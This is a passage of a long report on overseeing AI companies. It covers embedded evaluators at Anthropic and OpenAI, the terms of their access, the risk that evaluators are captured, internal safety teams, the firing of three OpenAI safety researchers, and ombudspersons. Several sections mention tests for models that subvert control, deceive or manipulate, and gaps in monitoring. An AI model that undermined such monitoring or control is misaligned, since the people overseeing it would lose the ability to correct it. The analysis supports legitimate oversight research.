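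They recommend starting with three subjects: the monitoring of a developer's internal AI agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the developer's models. All three are hard to judge from outside. Evaluators would get any further information they asked for unless the developer gave them a specific reason for refusing. The developer would have to justify refusals because evaluators who must justify every request can only ask for things they already suspect exist.

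Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every quarter. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and the company would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and how. These requirements target *a*, the last step in the chain from problem to correction. A company can easily accept a report and then do nothing, but that is harder when it must publish a plan. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government body if nothing else worked.

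The same paper acknowledges that developers have reasons to be cautious. Evaluators on site may come across trade secrets, and what they find could embarrass the company or help someone sue it. Its suggested precautions include supervising evaluators and keeping them physically away from unrelated work. Supervision makes rapport harder to build, however, because an engineer is unlikely to say much about a manager's mistakes while someone from the company is listening.

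### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) says they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, though it can still require METR to redact some sensitive material. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which tests what models know about virology.

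OpenAI announced its pilots with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research has the most precisely defined task. It is looking for subversion, which means a model undermining its developers' attempts to align or control it or its successors. Its team will test four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
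- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Each claim could turn out to be false, which makes the assessment more useful than a general opinion on whether OpenAI is careful. Apollo plans two public reports.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for some results and not others. METR is free to set its own priorities within that run. It can sample records of the model's behaviour, monitoring results, and versions of the model from different stages of training. A problem that arose only in a smaller run would fall outside the scope of this work. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

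Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models. It gets access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read their unedited written reasoning. It will also see selected internal tests, a large number of transcripts, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will study the inner workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and their main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire will publish some findings, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's leaders were not simply looking for a sale, but its shareholders now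 know that OpenAI was once interested in buying the company. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, though in this role it is closer to a consultant than an overseer.

The table compares the main terms of these arrangements with the open letter.

| | Open letter | OpenAI's pilots | Anthropic's arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Same as senior staff doing comparable work | Selected models, systems and records for each project | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team |
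| Length | None specified | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge |
| Conversations with staff | Candid and one-on-one | Apollo Research needs attestation or independent proof to publish what it hears | About 15 interviews in METR's autumn assessment |
| Redaction | For a short list of reasons, within a time limit | Confidential or non-public information | Certain sensitive information |
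| Telling readers about limits | Evaluators disclose their methods, access and terms | Apollo Research and Transluce can describe the limits on their work | METR can disclose whether redactions affected its findings |
| Evaluators | Several organisations | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | METR, SecureBio and Accenture |

Anthropic's terms on access are closer to the letter, but their results are not yet visible. METR did most of the work for its autumn assessment before the October announcement. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

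OpenAI's terms fall further short of the letter, but they improve on those it published a year earlier. Apollo and Transluce can now describe the conditions they work under. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but it cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Transluce can also take a dispute about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. If that doesn't resolve it, Transluce can raise the matter with the committee directly. This is valuable because the committee can delay a release. But the main terms that Transluce has published do not include the letter's protections against retaliation, such as limits on lawsuits.

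### Conversations that evaluators cannot publish

Under an unusual restriction, Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

This restriction bears on rapport because candid conversation is one of the main benefits of good relations. In the earlier example, an engineer mentions that nobody reads a monitoring system's alerts at weekends. If the system records when someone opens an alert, an evaluator can count the unopened ones and publish the result. But if the engineer instead says that a manager dismissed a warning during a chat in the corridor, there is no log of that chat, and the public will probably hear about it only if OpenAI confirms it. The evaluator may judge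 the risk higher because of the story but be unable to tell readers why.

Friendly staff can therefore raise *s*, the chance that an evaluator sees a problem, without raising *v* towards the public. The conversation may still be useful inside the company, where an evaluator can ask a manager to fix the weekend alerts without publishing anything.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for a rule like this. An employee may be mistaken, or may be talking about a system that another team runs. Staff might also stop chatting to evaluators if any casual remark could appear in a public report. A careful evaluator would look for a second source anyway. But when no record exists, the company under assessment decides whether the evaluator gets one.

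A company that chooses which facts to attest to can make a report misleading even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose staff tell an evaluator ten true facts that are favourable to the company and ten that are unfavourable. The evaluator confirms five of each from records. The company then attests to four of the remaining favourable facts but only one of the unfavourable ones, so the evaluator can publish nine favourable facts and six unfavourable ones. If readers learn only that the company declined five requests, they cannot tell that four of them concerned unfavourable facts. Evaluators should therefore describe the subject of each refusal as closely as their contract allows.

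Asking for attestation may also reveal who talked. If only four people knew that the manager had dismissed the warning, the company has only four people to suspect. Employees at OpenAI have recent reason to worry about this, since the company had dismissed safety staff by early October. Nolan (2026) discusses those dismissals in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. An evaluator can lower the risk by looking for records first and by sending requests in batches that mix information from many conversations, but an employee who understood how attestation works might still say nothing.

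The rules on whom Apollo can talk to add to this problem. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them. A worried employee not on the list therefore cannot discuss concerns with an evaluator in private. The employees on the list may be the best informed about Apollo's questions, but OpenAI has had a chance to leave out its critics.

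Attestation is also a favour the company can grant or withhold, like access and readmission. An evaluator who needs three statements confirmed before a deadline has a reason not to dispute a fourth. OpenAI could remove some of this pressure by letting the board committee, instead of managers, decide disputed requests. It could also agree to count a request unanswered after two weeks as a refusal, which Apollo could then report.

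### Criticism of OpenAI's pilots

Many critics compare the pilots with what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said these conversations help evaluators "find your blind spots". None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

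The evaluators' lack of Slack access is a serious loss, because informal messages show how people actually work. They might reveal that a team treats a required check as a formality. Staff might move such discussions elsewhere once evaluators had access, but the older messages would still be there.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

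This reply is partly persuasive, because Apollo and Transluce will see things that outsiders have rarely seen, and a company's first such project may sensibly be limited. The lack of standards is a weaker excuse. The open letter and the GovAI paper were only proposals, but they had been public for about two months, and Altman had set a standard for OpenAI in his pledge. Anthropic had also announced broader access a month earlier.

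Transluce says it will publish what further access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. The two organizations plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

In September, Apollo Research argued that meaningful external testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. In November it accepted less, agreeing to what it calls "scoped rules of access" at OpenAI. Apollo describes the project as a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, and calls its right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work an essential part of the agreement. By the standard Apollo set in September, the pilot does not count as a full external test.

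If an evaluator refuses narrow terms, it learns nothing and the company may invite someone less demanding. If it accepts them, the company can advertise the evaluator's name to people who will never read the conditions. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because nobody was forcing OpenAI to host credible evaluators, but he says they do not meet Altman's commitment and hopes they lead to something better.

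Accepting a company's restrictions seems better to me as long as evaluators can publish what the company refused, because outsiders can then see whether the terms improve. If Transluce's 2027 assessment has the same restrictions as the pilot, it will be much harder to excuse them as early problems with a new practice.

### Whether METR has the staff and authority to check Anthropic

Gyges raised a more basic objection four days after Altman's pledge, before Anthropic had announced its terms. Gyges argues that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic even with good access, because it lacks independence, staff and authority. The argument about independence draws on METR's social ties and finances, covered in earlier sections. The arguments about staff and authority would apply even if METR had no ties to Anthropic.

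METR had told the press that it employed about 35 people, and Gyges doubts that more than a small fraction of them work directly on evaluating models. Anthropic employs thousands. The first stage of Anthropic's large transcript scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look, and the company used Claude for this second stage. If six evaluators each read 100 transcripts a day for 250 working days, they would read 150,000, less than 2% of those flagged.

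How much this matters depends on what METR is trying to find. If a failure occurs in one of every 1,000 transcripts, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. A small team can therefore check whether a safety practice routinely fails, but it would probably miss a single serious incident among millions of transcripts. Amodei's pledge gave evaluators the jobs of verifying safety practices and reporting incidents, and Gyges's objection is much stronger against the second.

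Evaluators can use AI to search more widely, but this worked poorly in the OpenAI investigation. If they search a developer's records with the developer's own model, they may also repeat the model's mistakes. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in the EconoTimes report that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face has an interest in the question because it is in early discussions with Anthropic about working as an evaluator.

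Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever power it gives METR. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. As the previous section showed, the comparison is misleading about the evaluators' powers. Gyges calls it a malicious lie meant to sabotage regulation. The passage Gyges quotes does not establish that motive, and the duties it lists for evaluators do not include giving the company orders.

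Gyges also suggests that Anthropic could have signed a contract giving a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. Anthropic's October terms did not do this, but they strengthened METR's right to publish, which gives METR indirect influence. NPR reports that METR's autumn assessment led some people to call for new regulation of companies that use AI to build more powerful AI. METR could not have ordered Anthropic to slow down, but legislators who read the assessment could decide to act. This is a slow way to deal with a dangerous model, and it does not replace a board or agency that can stop a release.

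### Testing the charge of capture

METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report is one test of whether METR has come to serve Anthropic's interests. In it, METR accepted that the risk was low but found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That reason for reassurance will weaken as models improve, and an evaluator eager to please the company could easily have praised its safety work instead. The reviewers were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

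Anthropic had the right to veto the review, which could have encouraged METR to defer to the company. But METR made only minor changes to wording, clarity and method after Anthropic's feedback.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much one such review should change an outsider's view of METR. Suppose a captured evaluator would publish criticism this sharp 10% of the time, a mildly lenient one 40% of the time and an unbiased one 60% of the time. If the outsider initially thought METR was equally likely to be any of the three, the probabilities after the review would be about 9% for captured, 36% for mildly lenient and 55% for unbiased.

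| Description of the evaluator | Before the review | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Captured | 33% | 9% |
| Mildly lenient | 33% | 36% |
| Unbiased | 33% | 55% |

The review is therefore good evidence against outright capture but gives almost no evidence about mild leniency. A mildly lenient reviewer could easily call a report inadequate and still accept too quickly that the risk was low.

Anthropic could also address the criticism fairly easily, by publishing a better argument next time, without delaying a product. We would learn more from a finding that required a commercially damaging decision, such as holding back a model that a competitor was about to match. We can't tell from the review what METR would do in that case, or whether Anthropic would use its veto.

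The review also does not show how working inside a company affects judgement. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced employee-like access, and they worked only from the company's internal risk report. They describe the result as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who only read a document have much less chance to grow fond of the people who wrote it than reviewers who share an office with them.

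METR's autumn assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is somewhat better evidence on this question, because its staff spent eleven weeks on it and had much more contact with the company. METR did not simply repeat Anthropic's public account. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research a great deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was slightly under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

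METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement left readers with a firmer impression than Anthropic's evidence supported, though it was not false. An outsider without access to the private report could not have noticed this, and a captured evaluator would have had little reason to mention it.

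METR itself estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can't fully check the estimate because of the redactions mentioned earlier. Anthropic said these were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible here, because describing how a company is speeding up its research could help its rivals do the same. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing.

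Both publications are evidence against the claim that METR says whatever Anthropic wants. They do little to address Gyges's complaint about authority, because an honest evaluator can still be powerless. In the chain from problem to correction, they are evidence about *j* and *v*, but *a* depends on what Anthropic does next.

The October review will be most useful as a baseline. METR expects its future reviews to have different terms, and by then its staff may have spent months in Anthropic's offices. If their criticism becomes milder, outsiders will need to know whether Anthropic's safety case improved or the reviewers became more sympathetic. The two-team test of familiarity described earlier could help distinguish these explanations.

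## Safety staff employed by the company they check

An AI company's own safety staff have usually spent months testing its models and arguing with its engineers before an outside evaluator starts work there. They have the closest view of any overseer, but they depend most on the company.

### What the company controls

An AI company sets its safety researchers' pay and often gives part of it in shares. Suppose a researcher holds $2 million of shares, and delaying a product by six months would lower their value by 5%. If the company delayed the product on the researcher's advice, the researcher would lose $100,000. The researcher may never calculate this, but the experiments on auditors suggest that having an interest in the outcome can bias judgement without anyone noticing.

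The company also allocates the computing power that safety staff need to test large models. Product teams want the same chips, and the managers who divide them are under pressure to release products.

Hopes of promotion can also affect the independence of safety staff. Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, found that managers rated employees who challenged existing practices as worse performers than employees who spoke up in support of them, and were less likely to back the challengers' ideas. Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015) found that companies that use internal audit, the department that checks a company's own controls, as a training post for future managers had poorer financial reporting than others, though good supervision reduced the difference. A safety researcher who hopes to run a product team may be similarly reluctant to annoy the current product managers.

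Safety researchers have some bargaining power because rival companies want to hire them and journalists want to hear why they left. But resigning uses up that power, and the researcher loses access the same day.

### Inside the teams or in a separate unit

A company can place safety staff inside its product and research teams, or in a separate unit that reports to the board. Staff inside a team hear about a plan while it is still easy to change, and engineers are more likely to trust a colleague who helps with the work. But the team's manager writes their performance reviews, and they may end up judging safeguards they built themselves. A separate unit has more freedom to object, but it hears about problems later, and engineers may be wary of its members.

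The loss of NASA's space shuttle Columbia in 2003 showed what can go wrong when a safety organisation depends on the programme it checks. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because foam had damaged its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers had asked for pictures of the damage, but managers cancelled the request. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that safety staff had been present in the discussions but passive, and that the shuttle programme largely paid for its own safety organisation. It recommended that NASA headquarters take direct authority over those staff and fund them independently.

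Research on banks also supports having risk managers report to the board. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that US banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive did better during the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, found smaller losses on bad loans at banks whose risk managers had more authority and independence before the crisis. Cautious banks may have chosen both safer loans and stronger risk managers, so the reporting line may explain only part of the difference.

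In an experiment by Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), 172 experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud at a company. Some would report to management and others directly to the board's audit committee. The auditors felt more personally threatened when they had to report a high risk to the committee, and they gave lower estimates of the risk as a result. An employee who bypasses a manager to report bad news still has to work with that manager. Reporting directly to the board may therefore make staff less candid unless the board also protects their jobs and pay.

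A company could place safety staff both inside the teams and in a separate unit, with those inside the teams reporting what they see to the unit. The following invented figures use the chain from problem to correction.

| Placement | *s* | *j* | *v* | *a* | Chance of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the teams | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.144 |
| Separate unit | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.173 |
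| Both, with 80% of problems passed on | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.276 |

The combination does best here, but only because staff pass on most of what they see. If they pass on half, *s* falls to 0.4 and the company does no better than it would with the separate unit alone. Staff will pass on less if their colleagues regard every report to the unit as a betrayal.

### The case for internal audit

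Large companies in other industries often combine the placements through the "three lines" model. The first line builds and runs a product and manages its risks. The second line, made up of risk and compliance specialists, advises and challenges the first. The third line, made up of internal auditors, tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, applied this model to AI in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). He argues that dangerous abilities can appear in an AI model without anyone predicting or detecting them, and that the risks are hard to assess even afterwards. A board that hears about these risks only from management may misunderstand them. Internal auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate account of the risks, and receive concerns from staff.

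Under this model, most of an AI company's safety researchers would go on testing models and building safeguards, and a small team of auditors would check their work. For example, an auditor might check a claim that monitors cover all internal AI agents by tracing 50 randomly chosen agents through the logs. Professional standards for internal auditors presume that an auditor's objectivity is impaired when judging an activity that the auditor ran within the past year. The board should approve the appointment and removal of the head of audit.

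Evidence from other industries gives Schuett some support. Ege (2015) found less misconduct by managers at companies whose internal auditors were more competent and objective, although this may be because well-run companies both behave better and hire better auditors. Few auditors know how to judge whether a model is hiding its intentions, so an AI company would have to train auditors in AI or researchers in auditing. Internal auditors still work for the company, and its board may ignore them.

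The European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) adopts much of this approach. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board or a similar independent body that they are managing the most serious risks properly. Under the code, an internal audit function or its equivalent should support that person.

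### The bodies above the staff

At the leading companies, safety staff report their conclusions to bodies that vary in how much they depend on management. The table uses the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which are the companies' policies on severe risks.

| Body | Members | Main powers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Senior safety staff appointed by the chief executive | Reviews risks and safeguards, and makes recommendations | Management can reject its advice |
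| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Part-time directors, including Zico Kolter (chair) and Paul Christiano | Can delay or halt a release | Relies on the company for information and staff |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | One executive, Jared Kaplan from October 2024 | Approves decisions to train or release models, and receives reports that the company has broken its policy | Kaplan is also a co-founder and the chief science officer |
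| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic | Can elect a majority of the board | Has no direct say over releases |

Kaplan's two roles are a clear case of self-review, because he helps direct the research whose risks he has to judge. They also give him knowledge and authority that a compliance officer would lack, and engineers are unlikely to ignore him. The arrangement would be safer if somebody without a large shareholding also had to approve each release.

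The trustees are better placed to be impartial. Anthropic started with five in 2023, and they choose their own successors. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in 2025, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, joined in January 2026. But trustees who dislike a release can only try to influence the directors or, in time, replace them. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

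Christiano was one of the original trustees before he left in 2024 to work for the US government. His experience with both companies could help him notice when OpenAI's practices fall behind. It also shows how few people fill these posts.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

In 2023 OpenAI set up a separate Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the few months before August.

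OpenAI created a mission alignment team that September to promote its stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company later transferred the team's seven employees elsewhere and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". By mid-August 2026, Achiam had left OpenAI, as had Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). The teams responsible for aligning the most powerful models were also going through a messy reorganisation.

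These changes don't prove that OpenAI was pushing safety staff out. Several of its top commercial executives left in the same period, and moving researchers into product teams can bring them closer to decisions. But constant reorganisation makes it harder for safety staff to challenge the company, because a researcher who has spent six months persuading a manager to fix a monitoring gap has to start again when that manager leaves.

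### The dismissals of autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees. Tomek Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, worked on similar questions and on the same investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and previously led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute.

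OpenAI's first statement accused Korbak, Wang and Balesni of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*. A week later, on 8 October, the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. In it, they deny acting outside the mandates of their jobs and say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak.

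OpenAI replied publicly the next day. The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026) reports that the company referred to a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. OpenAI also praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas and said it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that all three broke its policies more than once.

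| Subject | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Punishment for speaking out on safety or working with outsiders | Violations of clear policies on sensitive information | Which policies, and what information |
| Korbak's contact with METR | OpenAI told him orally that his communication with METR was the reason, but talking to METR was his job | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluation group | What he told METR that OpenAI objected to, if anything |
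| Balesni's work with other organisations | He kept his managers informed, had senior support and removed sensitive details | No specific public response | Whether his managers approved what he shared |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | She had permission, asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes | No specific public response | Whether OpenAI had other complaints about her |

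The researchers also deny leaking to The Information, a news site that reported in September on a technique that might make OpenAI's newest models harder to monitor. They say the article undermined their own work. They had heard rumours about a board-level memo, but say OpenAI never raised it with them.

More details emerged on 22 October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in Signal, an encrypted messaging app, for chats with an outside safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved, but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company suspected a leak of model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three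 Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

OpenAI has a legitimate reason to be concerned about disappearing messages, because it can't check what its employees shared. The researchers also lose evidence that they shared nothing improper. But people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy too, so using them doesn't prove there was a leak.

The public evidence doesn't settle why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for "pacing", or slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. OpenAI dismissed only three people, so support for pacing can't be the whole explanation, though this doesn't rule out retaliation against especially active critics. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) notes that all three had posted about pacing or safety in September. It found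 no report of an outside review of either account.

### Go-betweens for outside evaluators

Some conclusions hold whichever account is right. An evaluator's contact inside a company has to discuss sensitive matters, so a general duty to protect sensitive information isn't enough for the contact to know what to say. The researchers describe the investigation as unprecedented and say OpenAI was writing its internal policies "in real time". OpenAI calls its policies clear, but it hasn't publicly identified the ones it says the researchers broke, so employees who rely on its public statements can't learn from the case what they are allowed to share.

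People say less when the rules about what they may share are unclear. A contact could lose their job for sharing a detail the rules might forbid, but will probably face no consequences for withholding it. If an evaluator's questions call for 100 facts and the rules are unclear about ten of them, a cautious contact will leave out all ten. The evaluator could report a formal refusal, but can't report these omissions without knowing about them.

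The contact's good relations with outsiders can also make the employer suspicious. Balesni had helped found an evaluation organisation, and the letter says close communication was essential to building trust with outside investigators. That history and those frequent conversations could worry a security team looking for a leak. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it can't do its work "without a high degree of trust". The contact needs the trust of both sides, but only the employer can dismiss them.

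METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. It may have had good reasons, such as confidentiality, but an evaluator that needs continued access to a company is in a weak position to defend its contact there.

A company and an evaluator could reduce these problems before an assessment starts by agreeing in writing on what the contact may share without permission, and by naming a manager who answers requests the contact is unsure about within a day. They could also communicate through a channel that keeps a record both sides can consult. A second contact would keep the evaluator's access from depending on one employee. If the company later wanted to dismiss a contact, the board's safety committee could examine the evidence first. The committee already handles confidential information, so OpenAI could let someone outside management check its reasons without publishing anything sensitive.

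The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or narrow outside evaluators' access. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). In November it announced four assessors, including METR, so that work continued. The assessors' access was narrower than Altman had promised in September, but no public evidence shows that the dismissals were the reason.

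### Assigned and sincere dissent

The three researchers' jobs involved finding problems, which may have made their warnings easier to ignore, because managers can tell themselves that a safety team is bound to worry. In related research, psychologists have compared people who sincerely disagree with a group to people who have been told to disagree.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with several versions of a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the majority. The sincere dissenter prompted the other participants to produce more and better solutions to a problem. A devil's advocate had less effect, even when the others knew that the advocate believed the argument. Playing a role seems to have made the argument less provoking, whatever the person believed. In another experiment that year, Nemeth's group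 found signs that a devil's advocate led people to think up more support for their original position.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) obtained a similar result with 201 managers and employees from businesses and public bodies. Participants worked on a decision in groups of three and chose what further information to read. Some groups agreed at the start, and others had a member who preferred a different option. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

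A sincere dissenter can help a group even when the dissenter is wrong. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave members of three-person groups different information about job candidates, so that each group could identify the best one only by combining what its members knew. Groups that disagreed at the start made better choices than groups that agreed, even when none of their members initially preferred the best candidate.

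Assigned dissent still seems better than none. Schwenk (1990) combined earlier experiments and found that a devil's advocate improved decisions compared with an expert's recommendation that nobody challenged. The experiments all involved short tasks, and most participants had no career at stake. They measured how dissent affects thinking and provide little evidence about what happens to the dissenter afterwards.

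Colleagues can also label a sincere dissenter a devil's advocate. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the US government, described a case of this in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). George Ball, a senior State Department official, opposed the escalation of the Vietnam War. His colleagues came to treat him as the official devil's advocate and regularly invited him to speak. By Thomson's account, this let Ball feel he had fought for his view and let the others feel they had heard it, while the escalation continued.

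A formal role gives safety staff some protection, because an employee who objects as part of the job looks less disloyal than one who volunteers an objection. Van Dyne, Kamdar and Joireman (2008) found that good relations with a supervisor did more to encourage speaking up among employees who saw speaking up as part of their job than among those who did not. Rapport and a formal duty may therefore strengthen each other.

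Safety staff, unlike devil's advocates, are supposed to judge whether there is a problem rather than object every time. An objection should worry a manager less if the same person often objects when nothing is wrong. Suppose a manager thinks a launch has a 10% chance of hiding a serious problem, and the safety team would object to 80% of launches with such a problem. If the team also objects to 10% of safe launches, its objection should raise the manager's estimate to 47%. If it objects to 40% of safe launches, the estimate should rise only to 18%. When a devil's advocate opposes every launch, the fact that they object should not change the estimate at all, although their arguments may still be good.

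A company can make it part of safety staff's job to challenge launches without expecting them to object every time, by asking for their judgement and letting them approve a launch when they find no serious problem. It should also record their objections, require the responsible manager to answer each one in writing, and compare the objections and answers with what happens later. A manager who dismisses warnings because "safety always says that" would have to show that the warnings were usually wrong. The board could use the same records to check whether staff who made good objections were later promoted, moved or dismissed.

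## Ombudspersons and confidential channels

A written record of objections helps only if staff are willing to object openly. An employee who has doubts about a launch but fears for their job may first want to talk to someone who will keep the conversation private and has no say over their pay. Ombudspersons can fill this role, although the title is used for two very different jobs.

### Two kinds of ombudsperson

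A classical ombudsman investigates the public's complaints about government. Sweden created the first such office in 1809, and many countries have copied it. The legislature appoints the ombudsman, and the law usually lets the office demand documents and publish its findings. Agencies can often reject its recommendations, but a public report makes that embarrassing.

An organisational ombuds (the profession's preferred short form) works inside a university, company or public agency, which appoints and pays them. They listen to people's concerns, explain the options, carry messages and mediate disputes. They don't run formal investigations or decide who is right, and they can't order anyone to do anything.

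The International Ombuds Association's *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice* (2022) bases the profession's standards on four principles.

- Independence: the ombuds reports to the highest authority possible in the organisation and holds no other post that could compromise the role, according to standards that the International Ombuds Association was revising in January 2026. Older standards, which it published as the International Ombudsman Association, give the ombuds sole discretion over whether and how to act on a concern.
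- Impartiality: the ombuds takes no side, not even that of the person who brings the concern.
- Informality: the ombuds takes no part in formal investigations or disciplinary decisions.
- Confidentiality: the ombuds repeats nothing without permission. The association's older code of ethics allows one exception, for an imminent risk of serious harm.

A report to a company hotline usually starts a process that the company controls, while a conversation with an ombuds normally leads to no action unless the visitor agrees.

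### From first contact to resolution

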